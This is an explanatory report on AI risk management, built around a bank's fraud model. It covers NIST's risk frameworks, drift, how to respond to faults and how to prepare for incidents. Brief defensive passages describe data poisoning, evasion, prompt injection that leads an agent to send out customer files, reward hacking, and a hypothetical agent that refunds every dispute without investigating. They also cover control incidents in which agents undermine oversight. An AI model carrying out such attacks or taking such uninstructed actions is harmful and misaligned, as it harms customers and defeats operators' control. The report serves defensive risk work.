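# Managing the risks of AI systems from design to retirement, and choosing between retraining a faulty model live and taking it offline

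## Risk frameworks, the AI life cycle and the responses to a fault

A bank uses a model to score card payments for fraud. The model works well for a year, then begins to miss a kind of fraud it used to stop. The bank can retrain the model on recent payments while it keeps scoring, or add a rule around it, such as a temporary hold on large payments to new merchants. It can also return to an earlier version, or switch the model off and use another method. Each option has drawbacks. Hurried retraining may introduce new errors, a blunt rule annoys honest customers, and a bank that switches its model off still has to decide which payments to let through.

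AI risk management is the practice of preparing for such decisions and making them methodically. It covers the whole life of a system, from working out what could go wrong and choosing safeguards to monitoring the system in use and repairing or retiring it when it fails. Much of the guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes one risk management framework for the security of information systems in general and another for AI. Both are abbreviated RMF, so this report calls them the "security RMF" and the "AI RMF".

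### How a trained model works, and why it can get worse

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In a trained model, the developer chooses the general form of a calculation, and the numbers in it, called parameters, are learned from data. A simple fraud model may have a few thousand parameters, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions.

Training sets the model's parameters. The developer collects training data, here past payments labelled "fraud" or "genuine", and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters until the model's answers come close to the labels. The model computes a score *s* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* stands for the details of a payment (amount, merchant, country, time of day) and *θ* for the parameters. Inference is the use of the finished model on a new *x*, and it usually leaves *θ* unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing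 model on a smaller, more specific dataset, as when a bank buys a general fraud model and trains it on its own customers' payments.

The code that prepares the inputs and the threshold above which the bank blocks a payment are outside the model, so staff can change them without changing *θ*.

The model can get worse even if its code and parameters have not changed since release, because its accuracy also depends on the payments it processes. Practitioners call the cause drift. Sometimes the inputs change, as when customers travel more and the model receives many foreign payments of a sort that was rare in its training data. Sometimes the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. If criminals discover that small payments to streaming services attract no attention, a payment that was almost certainly genuine last year may now be a warning sign, but the old parameters still give it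 a low score. A team that monitors only changes to code and settings would find nothing in its records to explain the losses.

The *Executive Summary* (2023) of NIST's AI RMF lists changing data among the ways AI differs from traditional software. Training data "can change over time, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", and the effects on the system are hard to understand. The summary also says that failures are difficult to detect and respond to because AI systems and their surroundings are complex.

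### The seven steps of the security RMF

The security RMF, which NIST publishes as Special Publication (SP) 800-37, is a procedure with an official decision near its end. NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) lists its seven steps.

In the *prepare* step, an organisation gets ready to manage security and privacy risks, for example by deciding who is accountable for the system. In the *categorise* step, it grades the system by the harm a breach would cause. *Step 1 identify risks and define protection requirements*, a handbook page from the security-certification body HITRUST, describes the federal rule, under which agencies grade each system low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each of the three, the most sensitive type of information in the system determines the grade. If a fraud system holds account numbers rated high for confidentiality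 and merchant addresses rated low, the system is rated high for confidentiality.

The organisation then *selects* controls, which are safeguards such as access limits, tests or change records. NIST catalogues controls in SP 800-53 and is working on control overlays for AI systems. An overlay selects and adapts the catalogue's controls for one kind of system. The organisation *implements* the controls by putting them in place and documenting how they work. It *assesses* them by checking that they are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired results.

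Next, in the *authorise* step, a senior official judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, allows the system to operate. In an older NIST description, this judgement covers risk to the organisation's own operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation. The organisation then *monitors* the controls and the risks for as long as the system runs.

The procedure produces an authorisation to operate, for which a senior official is accountable, and a set of supporting documents. NIST's new guidance on the central planning documents, finished in June 2026, emphasises machine-readable data that organisations can collect automatically. US federal agencies are the main users, since the procedure helps them meet their duties under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. NIST offers it to any organisation for any technology, so a private bank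 could adopt it voluntarily.

It fits a trained model a little awkwardly, because the official authorises the system as assessed, and the bank then changes the model's parameters every month by retraining it. The bank can deal with this in the monitoring step, but it has to decide for itself how large a change requires a new assessment.

### The four functions of the AI RMF

NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It had worked on the framework for 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. The framework is voluntary. It has four functions, each divided into categories and subcategories of good practice, rather than a sequence of steps that leads to an authorisation. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) turned the four functions into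 a questionnaire for companies and explained each in plain terms, which the bank's case can illustrate.

*Map* means learning about the system's risks and opportunities. The bank writes down what the fraud model is for, whom it affects (including customers whose cards it blocks by mistake) and its failure modes, the distinct ways it can go wrong. *Measure* means assessing those risks with figures or other evidence. Under Measure 2.11, the subcategory on fairness and bias, the bank would check whether the model blocks honest customers from one group more often than those from another, and record the result. *Manage* means acting on the findings to reduce risks and keep the benefits. *Govern* means organising all of this across the institution, with policies and clear responsibilities.

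The AI RMF also covers a wider range of harm. NIST lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, which also include safety, security, privacy and fairness. The drifting fraud model lacks that first characteristic, even though nobody has broken into it.

An organisation that follows the AI RMF ends up with documented practices and test results, but no certificate or authorisation. It may also write or adopt a profile, which is a version of the framework for one setting. Banks can also use a version for the financial sector, which is voluntary like the original. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* reports that a partnership under the US Treasury produced it in February 2026, with 230 controls under the same four functions.

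The AI RMF is voluntary, but Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, observes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, so a supplier may have little choice about using it. A company can also endorse the framework and do little of the work. In earlier research that Dotan and colleagues cite, 76% of large companies reported AI ethics commitments, staff or public advocacy in 2022, while 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Those figures predate the framework and the present wave of adoption, and practice may have improved since. The figure for incident logs matters most here, because a bank without one will struggle to say when its model began to fail.

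Three other documents are often mentioned with these two. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, also from NIST, sets high-level security outcomes under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes a draft that applies these outcomes to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, and accredited bodies can certify organisations against it. Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, to AI.

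### Where the tasks fall in a system's life

The AI RMF describes a life cycle for AI systems, which Dotan and colleagues group into three stages: planning and design; data collection and model building, including verification and validation; and deployment, including use, operation and monitoring. The table matches the tasks of both frameworks to those stages. The security RMF applies to any kind of system, so its place in the table is inferred from what each step involves.

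| Stage | Security RMF | AI RMF | The bank's fraud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Prepare, categorise, select | Govern; mainly Map | The bank settles the model's purpose, its owner and the errors it can tolerate |
| Data collection and model building | Implement, assess | Govern; mainly Measure, with more mapping as the builders learn | The bank labels past payments, trains the model and tests it on payments it has not seen |
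| Deployment | Authorise (at the entrance), monitor | Govern; Measure again; Manage, including the post-deployment tasks | The model scores live payments; the bank watches it, repairs it and one day retires it |

The functions correspond loosely to the stages. Only Govern is designed to run through every stage, but the questionnaire draws on several functions at each one. Some tasks do belong to a particular stage. Dotan and colleagues give the example of subcategory Manage 4.1, which becomes relevant only once the system is in use. It calls for plans to monitor the deployed system, including ways to collect user input, hear appeals, override the system, respond to incidents, recover, manage changes and decommission the system.

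Nearly everything the bank might do about its failing model therefore falls under a single subcategory. Retirement is one item on that list and has no separate stage in this grouping. The subcategory applies after deployment, but it concerns plans, so a bank that starts writing its plan on the day it discovers the missed fraud has started too late.

Retraining also makes the stages overlap. While the bank gathers new payments and trains a replacement, the old version is still scoring, so the system is in the second and third stages at once. The bank then has to do the tasks of both stages, often with the same staff.

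### A framework under revision and a new official name

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF is still the latest published version, but NIST is revising it, according to a notice on its website in August 2026. Any reference to an "AI RMF 2.0" is therefore worth checking against that site. Part of the revision is political, because the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has also supplemented the framework with a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

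Guidance on responding to AI malfunctions is at an earlier stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The bank's problem would fall under the second part, if NIST writes it.

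On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and leaves earlier documents as they are. For now the new term has the same meaning as the old one in federal law, although the order also called for a proposed new definition by late November 2026. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human, but the official term does not imply that level of ability and also covers systems such as a card-fraud model.

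Readers will see both "AI" and "super intelligence" for some time, often together. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its old AI topic page with a new title, still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" the day after the order. By November, NIST was writing about "super intelligence (SI) incidents" in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

The abbreviation "SI" can cause confusion, because the SP 800-53 catalogue has long used it for a family of controls called System and Information Integrity. Control SI-02, for instance, concerns repairing software flaws and is not specific to AI.

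### The responses to a fault

The bank's options have common names, although usage varies between organisations. *Live retraining* means updating or replacing a model's learned parameters while the service it supports keeps running. The bank may well train the new version on separate machines and swap it in overnight, which is still live retraining because customers can pay by card throughout. A *patch* is a change around the model, such as a filter, a rule, an instruction or a lower threshold for blocking payments, that limits a fault without retraining. A *rollback* is a return to an earlier version of the model or its configuration.

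*Suspension* takes the model out of service with the intention of restarting it. *Decommissioning* removes it for good, and the organisation then has to deal with its connections, access rights and data. In either case, a *fallback* must do the model's work. This can be an older model, fixed rules, people, or a reduced service, such as a lower spending limit on every card.

General risk management uses coarser terms. In a quick-start guide to the security RMF, NIST (2024) lists five things an organisation can do about a risk: accept, avoid, mitigate, share or transfer it. Retraining, patching and rollback all mitigate the risk. Suspension avoids only the errors of this particular model, because the criminals are still there and the fallback will make errors of its own. Insurance would transfer part of the loss but would not stop any bad payments. If the bank notices the fault and waits a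 week for better evidence, it has accepted the risk for that week, even if no one has formally signed off on it.

Whichever response the bank chooses will also affect the model's *downstream components*, which are the programs, other models and people that use its output. At the bank, these might include a second model that ranks suspicious cases for investigators, and the investigators themselves, who know from experience what a score of 0.8 usually means. A retrained model may catch more fraud but give the same payment a different score, so the second model and the investigators would be interpreting scores using a scale that no longer applies.

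## Which AI failures a security framework covers

A security team that becomes responsible for an AI system already has access limits, logs, change records and tests, and people who know how to audit them. A sensible start is to list the ways the system could fail and check which existing controls would prevent or reveal each one. The team will find a control that helps with most attacks, but it will find fewer for unintended failures, and some of those cover only a small part of the problem.

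Security frameworks protect three properties of information. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can see it, *integrity* means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and *availability* means that authorised users can get it when they need it. The bank loses confidentiality if someone copies its customer file, integrity if someone alters a payment record, and availability if the scoring service crashes. A fraud model that has become worse at spotting fraud does not obviously fit any of these categories.

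### Attacks on AI systems

NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by what the attacker wants to damage. It covers predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts as the fraud model does, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

*Poisoning* happens during training, when an attacker adds or alters training examples or changes the model's parameters directly. If criminals got fraudulent payments labelled "genuine", the bank's next model would learn to let similar payments through, which is a loss of integrity. Poisoning can also make a model too inaccurate to use, which is a loss of availability.

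*Evasion* is also a loss of integrity. It happens after release and does not change the model. The attacker changes an input, often in a way that people would not notice, so that the model misreads it. In a well-known example, vision systems classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs.

In a *privacy attack*, someone sends queries to a working model and uses the answers to learn about its training data or the model itself. The attacker may want to know whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or to learn enough to copy the model. Security staff would normally call this a loss of confidentiality.

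*Misuse* fits the three properties least well. A user can get around a generative model's safeguards and obtain help with something harmful while the model's data stay secret and intact and the service keeps running. Vassilev and colleagues give misuse its own category, which they apply only to generative AI.

The taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they control and what they know. Some can alter training data or source code, while others can only send queries, as any customer could. The classification helps a team choose controls, because many controls work by removing a capability. If only two employees can edit the bank's fraud labels, an outsider has to alter them indirectly, perhaps by filing false disputes about payments.

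Such controls reduce the risk but do not remove it. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them. The list of attacks is also growing. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy, SP 2400-102, which concentrates on attacks against AI agents. Comments close on 18 December.

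### How the control overlays use the list of attacks

NIST is turning this list into guidance through its control overlays for AI. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 2026. Its web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, gives the current name as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The page lists five proposed uses for the overlays: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of developers. All five concern confidentiality, integrity and availability.

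The most detailed piece so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued in January for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI. NIST's staff first match the attacks in AI 100-2 to controls in the SP 800-53 catalogue. They then mark the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming it has graded the system "moderate" and adopted the standard controls for that grade. Finally, they adapt the controls to two example systems, one that predicts when machinery will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants' CVs.

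The outline covers eleven controls. Five are in the standard moderate set, so a team that meets NIST's assumption only has to extend them. The other six are additions to that set.

Control AC-06, least privilege, is an example of an extension. It gives each user only the access that their job requires. NIST applies it to programs as well as people, and suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the scoring service and the monitoring tools, each limited to particular datasets and model files. At the bank, the retraining program could then read the fraud labels but not edit them, and the scoring service could use the model's parameters but not change them. The outline links AC-06 to data poisoning and model poisoning.

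Other extensions deal with changes to the system. Under CM-02, the organisation keeps a record of the system's approved configuration, and the outline adds machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and the model to that record. Under RA-05, the organisation scans for vulnerabilities, and the outline recommends a new scan after any significant change to the model or pipeline. The bank's monthly retraining might well count as a significant change, although the outline does not define "significant".

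The additions include SC-07(10), which concerns the removal of data from a system. Security teams usually apply it to files leaving a network. A model can also leak information through its ordinary answers, so the outline suggests testing whether an outsider could extract training data or details of the model by querying it.

Some of the matching is still rough. NIST links SC-05(03), a control against overload, to model extraction, although AI 100-2 has a separate entry for queries designed to waste a model's computing resources. Nearly fifty other controls are listed by name only, including useful ones such as fail-safe procedures (SI-17) and records of where data came from (SR-04). A team would have to work out for itself how these apply to a model.

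Full drafts of the introductory volume and the predictive-AI overlay were due by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and the whole series was due to be final in 2027. In late October the project page still listed nothing newer than the January outline. For now, a team can use the overlays as worked examples but cannot claim to comply with them.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

The overlays deal with individual controls, while NIST's draft profile of its Cybersecurity Framework covers what a security programme as a whole should achieve. This draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), divides the subject into three areas: securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these, "Secure", would help much with the bank's fraud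 model.

According to the draft, AI vulnerabilities tend to be harder to find, confirm, diagnose and document than those of other computer systems, and some are inherent in the model or its training data. This matters for any later repair. A bank can replace a faulty software library in an afternoon, but if the weakness is in what the model learned, there may be no small part to replace.

The draft's introduction acknowledges that AI can make mistakes and give confident but incorrect answers. However, the draft covers only cybersecurity, so an organisation could achieve every outcome in the profile and still have an inaccurate model.

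The draft dates from December 2025, and NIST planned to follow it with a fuller public draft in 2026. NIST later reported that a January workshop had gathered comments for that version, but no newer draft seems to have appeared by early November. The text may matter before it is final. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could treat it as a benchmark for reasonable security, even though it isn't binding. That would put pressure on the bank to defend its model against attack, but little pressure to keep the model accurate.

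### Failures without an attacker

In AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design and implementation flaws can cause failures such as inaccuracy without any attacker, but they leave those flaws out of scope. Their definition of an integrity violation requires deliberate interference, so it covers a poisoned fraud-detection model but not one that has drifted, even though both perform badly against their intended objective.

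Appendix B of the AI RMF is more useful here because it describes how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. For example, training data may represent real conditions poorly, and drift may make corrective maintenance more frequent. The appendix, written in 2023, also lists problems that security and privacy guidance did not handle adequately at the time. These include evasion and model extraction, which the overlays now address, and harmful bias, which the January outline mentions only briefly.

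**Drift.** The outline's text on CM-04, the control for analysing the impact of changes, warns that a minor configuration change could introduce drift or bias or make outputs less accurate. The overlap with the bank's problem is real but narrow, since CM-04 applies when the organisation changes something, whereas the bank's model got worse because customers and criminals changed their behaviour. NIST also labels each worked control with an attack number from the AI 100-2 taxonomy. That taxonomy has no number for drift, so CM-04 carries the number for evasion.

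Drift and evasion can be hard to separate in practice. Criminals who switch to small streaming payments to get past the model are engaging in evasion, but they also cause drift. A security team might spend a week looking for whoever is probing the model, while the data scientists start retraining it. Both responses would be reasonable, so the bank needs a way to get the two teams to discuss the problem together.

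**Confident false output.** Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot that tells a customer disputed payments are refunded within 24 hours, when the real limit is ten days. The chatbot has not revealed a secret, no one has altered the bank's policy document, and the service is running normally. Output filtering (SI-15) could block an answer that contains a card number, but it could catch the wrong refund time only if someone had connected the filter to the correct policy.

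A model with a **badly chosen objective** can succeed at its training task and still fail at its job. If the bank trains its model to minimise the number of missed frauds, the model may catch hundreds of $5 frauds and miss a few of $20,000. Under control SA-15(01) in the outline, organisations should set quality metrics and not deploy models that fall short of them, but this model would pass if the metric were also the number of frauds caught. *Reward hacking* is a related failure, in which a system finds a way to score well that its designers did not want.

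**Feedback from the model's own decisions.** A model's decisions can affect the data for its next round of training. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments to new merchants, 100 of them fraudulent. Its model blocks 300 payments, of which 80 are fraudulent and 220 honest, and misses the other 20 frauds. If the bank records all 300 blocked payments as fraud, along with the 20 missed ones, its next training set will contain 320 frauds, a rate of 32% when the true rate is 10%. The next model will probably block more honest payments to new merchants and make the following dataset worse.

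Both of NIST's example systems could have this problem. The CV screener learns from interviews and hires, so it gets no direct evidence about the applicants it rejected. The maintenance model learns from the maintenance that machines actually needed, but if a mechanic replaces a part early, nobody finds out how long it would have lasted. The outline describes how both systems are updated, but none of its eleven worked controls deals with the missing outcomes. A method that starts from attacks is unlikely to find the problem, because every record is genuine and every user has permission.

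**Uninstructed actions by agents.** An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, usually a generative model connected to software tools. A bank might ask one to clear a backlog of disputes and find that it has refunded everyone without investigating. Security controls are more useful here than for the other failures in this group, because a limit on what an agent can do works whatever the reason for its behaviour. However, least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its task requires, would not have stopped the refunds if the task required permission to issue them.

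### When the AI system is the source of the incident

Agents have also led US agencies to define a new kind of incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) is voluntary guidance from the standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies (which may be implicit), controls or security measures its operator has set to limit its task or keep it under human oversight. Anything that creates a foreseeable risk of such an incident without causing one counts as a near-miss.

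The guidance distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident as defined in US law, in which a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves physical equipment without permission may cause only a control incident.

The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an operator or an attacker directed. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. If the agent then sends customer files to the attacker, NIST, NSA and CISA count its action as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. But a team that discovers missing files may not know for days whether anybody planted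 an instruction, so it has to limit the damage before it can classify the incident.

Most of the failures that involve no attacker fit neither definition. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", and events that violate or threaten to violate the law or security policies. Customers who change their habits are not acting without authority, and a fraud model that scores poorly is not an agent taking uninstructed actions. Read literally, the legal definition might cover a biased CV screener, because discrimination in hiring can break the law, but few security teams would think to open a case.

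NIST's plans for its incident guidance partly fill this gap. It plans to update its general guide, SP 800-61, although it finished the current revision only in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). On 2 November, NIST published IR 8621, its report on a May 2026 workshop. According to MeriTalk, participants pointed out that a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds two practical difficulties. An AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure. An agent may also have access to several connected services, so disconnecting one machine may not stop it.

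NIST is considering a two-part revision. The first part would suit poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunctions. NIST's slides give false output, reward hacking and operational failures in critical infrastructure as examples of malfunction. Feedback would presumably belong there too. The road map has no deadlines, so organisations need their own procedures in the meantime.

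### Matching failure modes to controls

The table shows how a team might record its findings. NIST's January outline supports the main pairings for poisoning, evasion, privacy attacks and drift. The remaining pairings and the last two columns are inferences from what the controls require.

| Failure mode | Control that applies | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Least privilege (AC-06), provenance (SR-04) | People or programs that edit training data without permission | False examples from an approved source, such as customers' disputes |
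| Evasion | Real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)), input validation (SI-10) | Malformed inputs and bursts of test payments | A normal-looking payment shaped to get a low score |
| Privacy attacks | Preventing exfiltration (SC-07(10)) | Unusual queries, and leaks that testers can reproduce | Slow querying from many accounts |
| Misuse of a generative model | Output filtering (SI-15) | Recognisable forbidden content | Harmful help that looks like an ordinary answer |
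| Drift | Impact analysis (CM-04), continuous monitoring (CA-07) | Effects of the organisation's own changes, and falling accuracy if someone has chosen to track it | Changes in behaviour outside the organisation, if staff monitor only security |
| Confident false output | Output filtering (SI-15) | Answers in the wrong format or with banned content | A false answer in the right format |
| Badly chosen objective | Quality metrics (SA-15(01)) | A model that scores below the agreed level | A model that scores well on the wrong measure |
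| Feedback from own decisions | Provenance (SR-04) | Labels that came from the model, if the records show it | Outcomes that nobody observed |
| Uninstructed actions by an agent | Least privilege (AC-06) | Attempts to use systems outside its permissions | Harmful actions within its permissions |

### Should organisations adapt their security frameworks?

In a talk abstract that NIST (2026) published for the May workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity described two camps among people who advise on AI incidents. One treats AI as ordinary IT that existing plans already cover, and the other wants to start afresh.

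The practical case for adapting an existing framework is strong. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* observes that many organisations already use SP 800-53 and have procedures for planning controls and assessing whether they work. A new framework would need new staff, new audits and several years for people to agree on its terms. The security RMF is also more binding, at least in US federal agencies, because a system needs formal authorisation to operate, which the AI RMF does not require.

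Much of the advice is familiar, even for agents. The October guidance lists ten technical measures for preparing for control incidents and cites existing security guidance for nine of them. The exception is the advice to give agents instructions that clearly state the task and its limits.

The SP 800-53 catalogue allows for both accidents and changing systems. Critics therefore overstate the problem when they say that it assumes an adversary and a system that stays fixed between approvals, an objection they make to security frameworks in general. Security staff have always planned for accidents, and the controls that NIST proposes for predictive AI include automatic voltage regulation and environmental alarms. In its outline of these controls, NIST also warns that uncontrolled updates can make a model overload its own service, with no attacker involved. The outline allows for change by including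 "dynamic models" in the approved configuration and treating maintenance as a separate phase.

The objection applies more strongly to the way NIST chooses controls for the overlays. Its staff start from a taxonomy that contains only attacks, so the overlays cover a failure without an attacker only by accident, as they did with drift under CM-04. A record of the approved configuration has a similar limit, because a drifting model still matches it exactly.

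An organisation can correct much of this without waiting for NIST. It can keep the catalogue but start from a longer list of failures, adding drift, false output, poor objectives, feedback and uninstructed actions to the attacks in AI 100-2. Some of these failures will have a weak control or none. They need an owner outside the security team, because judging whether a refund policy is correct or a fraud metric makes sense takes knowledge of the bank's business. They also need different evidence, such as error rates on recent cases and reviews by experienced staff, which is covered by the Measure function of the AI RMF but which a security assessor would not normally collect.

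## What to settle before release

Some failures that security controls miss will appear only when a system is in use, and staff will then have to rely on the records, permissions and alternatives already in place. The six most important preparations are an inventory of models, a map of their connections, stored versions, a tested fallback, thresholds for action, and a named person with the authority to stop the system. The order is practical, since a bank must know which models it has before it can map their connections.

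In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) argues for this kind of work from his experience running the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents. He reports that the fastest responders had prepared better but did not have more tools or bigger teams. His slides give no figures, so they are more useful as a list of mistakes to avoid than as evidence of how often things go wrong.

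### The six preparations

An *inventory* records what each model is for, including any the organisation bought, along with who owns it, which version is running and where it came from. Without one, if a supplier tells the bank that the merchant categories it provides have been wrong since Tuesday, someone has to ask every department whether it has a model that uses them, which can take days. Saul adds that AI systems create accounts, keys and access tokens that never appear in the inventories responders rely on. When an attacker steals one, the team can't tell what it gives access to, or which part of the business will stop if they cancel it.

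*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued in 2026, describes a model inventory as common industry practice. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, which excludes fixed rules. A bank that built its inventory on that definition would omit a rule it had added as a temporary patch, even if the rule still blocked real payments, so it is safer to include fixed rules in the inventory too.

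The *dependency map* shows what feeds each model and what uses its output. The fraud model takes in payment records, merchant categories from a supplier and labels from the disputes team. Its scores go to the model that ranks cases, the investigators and the program that texts customers about blocked cards. According to Saul, teams without a map improvise and can do more damage than the attacker did. Shutting down an agent can corrupt data that other systems use, and rolling back a model can break the services that depend on it. For each component, he recommends writing down the ways to contain a fault, the harm each would do to the business and who may accept that harm. Engineers and business managers should then rehearse the decision together.

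The bank also needs *stored versions* of everything used to produce a score: the model's parameters, its training data, the code that prepares the inputs, and settings such as the blocking threshold. Keeping only the parameters can make a rollback dangerous. Suppose the March model expects amounts in dollars, but in June a programmer changes the input code to supply cents. If the bank restores the March model in October without also restoring the old code, the model will read every $50 payment as $5,000. Saul also finds that customers lack version histories, logs and drift measurements, which nobody can collect after the event.

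The next job is to test the *fallback*, ideally by running part of the service on it for a few hours. Perhaps the bank plans to replace the model with a rule that holds every payment above $500 to a new merchant. The rule may work as written and still stop 12,000 payments a day, when the investigators can review only 2,000. The map is also useful here. If the fallback is last year's model and relies on the same supplier's merchant categories as the current one, one bad data feed will disable both.

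*Thresholds* define in advance how bad a result has to be before someone acts. Without them, staff will argue about whether a week of poor results is bad enough to act on, and those who built the model may prefer to wait. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model whose results stay outside the bank's established limits.

A threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose the model normally catches 90% of frauds and the bank checks 200 confirmed frauds each week. If the frauds are independent of each other, the weekly figure will fall below 87% about one week in fifteen, or three or four times a year, even if the model has not changed. If the bank acts only after two such weeks in a row, it can expect a false alarm about once in four years. Waiting for the second week means an extra week of losses when the fault is real, so the bank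 might add a much lower limit, say 75%, at which it switches to the fallback immediately.

Finally, the bank has to name a person with authority to stop the system. Otherwise, the decision will go up the management chain while losses grow. This person needs a deputy for nights and weekends, the technical access to make the switch, and a limit, agreed in advance, on how much business they may lose without asking anyone. They should probably not belong to the team that built the model. The Federal Reserve guidance mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators, and calls for challenge from experts with enough independence and standing to get changes made.

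### Grading systems by consequence

Few organisations can do all this thoroughly for every model. To help a bank decide where to focus, the April guidance grades models by *materiality*, which combines exposure and purpose. *Exposure* is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the portfolio. A model that scores every card payment is material on exposure alone. *Purpose* is what the model is for, and assessing it takes judgement. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to record that it exists, monitor it, and watch for changes that would make it material.

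The guidance calls the model's own weaknesses *inherent risk*. This risk increases with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions it makes, and also depends on the quality of its data. A bank judges the overall risk by considering inherent risk and materiality together. Even a sound, accurate model can be risky if people misuse it, for example if the lending department used fraud scores to decide who gets a loan.

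Sound practice under the guidance also includes assessing *aggregate risk*, because models may depend on each other or share data, assumptions and methods. A small model that sorts merchants into categories has little exposure of its own, but if the fraud, credit and spending-limit models all use its categories, one error can affect all three at once. A reasonable rule, which goes further than the guidance, is to grade a component at least as high as the most important system that relies on it, unless that system has a fallback that doesn't need the component.

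SR 26-2 replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers the fraud model but not the bank's chatbot. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. The agencies reply, in effect, that a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls on those systems. They also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC),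 which supervises national banks.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The framework suggests classifying each use by the possible consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how much human oversight there is. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

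National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists further factors, including whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data are and whether staff can trace an output to its source. The framework has four illustrative tiers and no scoring formula. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 1 as the most critical, with significant autonomy and a possible customer or financial impact, and Tier 4 as tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data. An agent that issues refunds would probably be in Tier 1, and a drafting assistant with no access to customer records in Tier 4. The chatbot that misstates the refund deadline would fall between them.

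Human oversight of a high-consequence system means little unless staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to the framework described in Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Under the same framework, a single validation may not be enough if model updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications can change a system's behaviour. A bank that rents its chatbot's model could find that the supplier has changed it overnight, so the inventory should record who can alter a system as well as who owns it.

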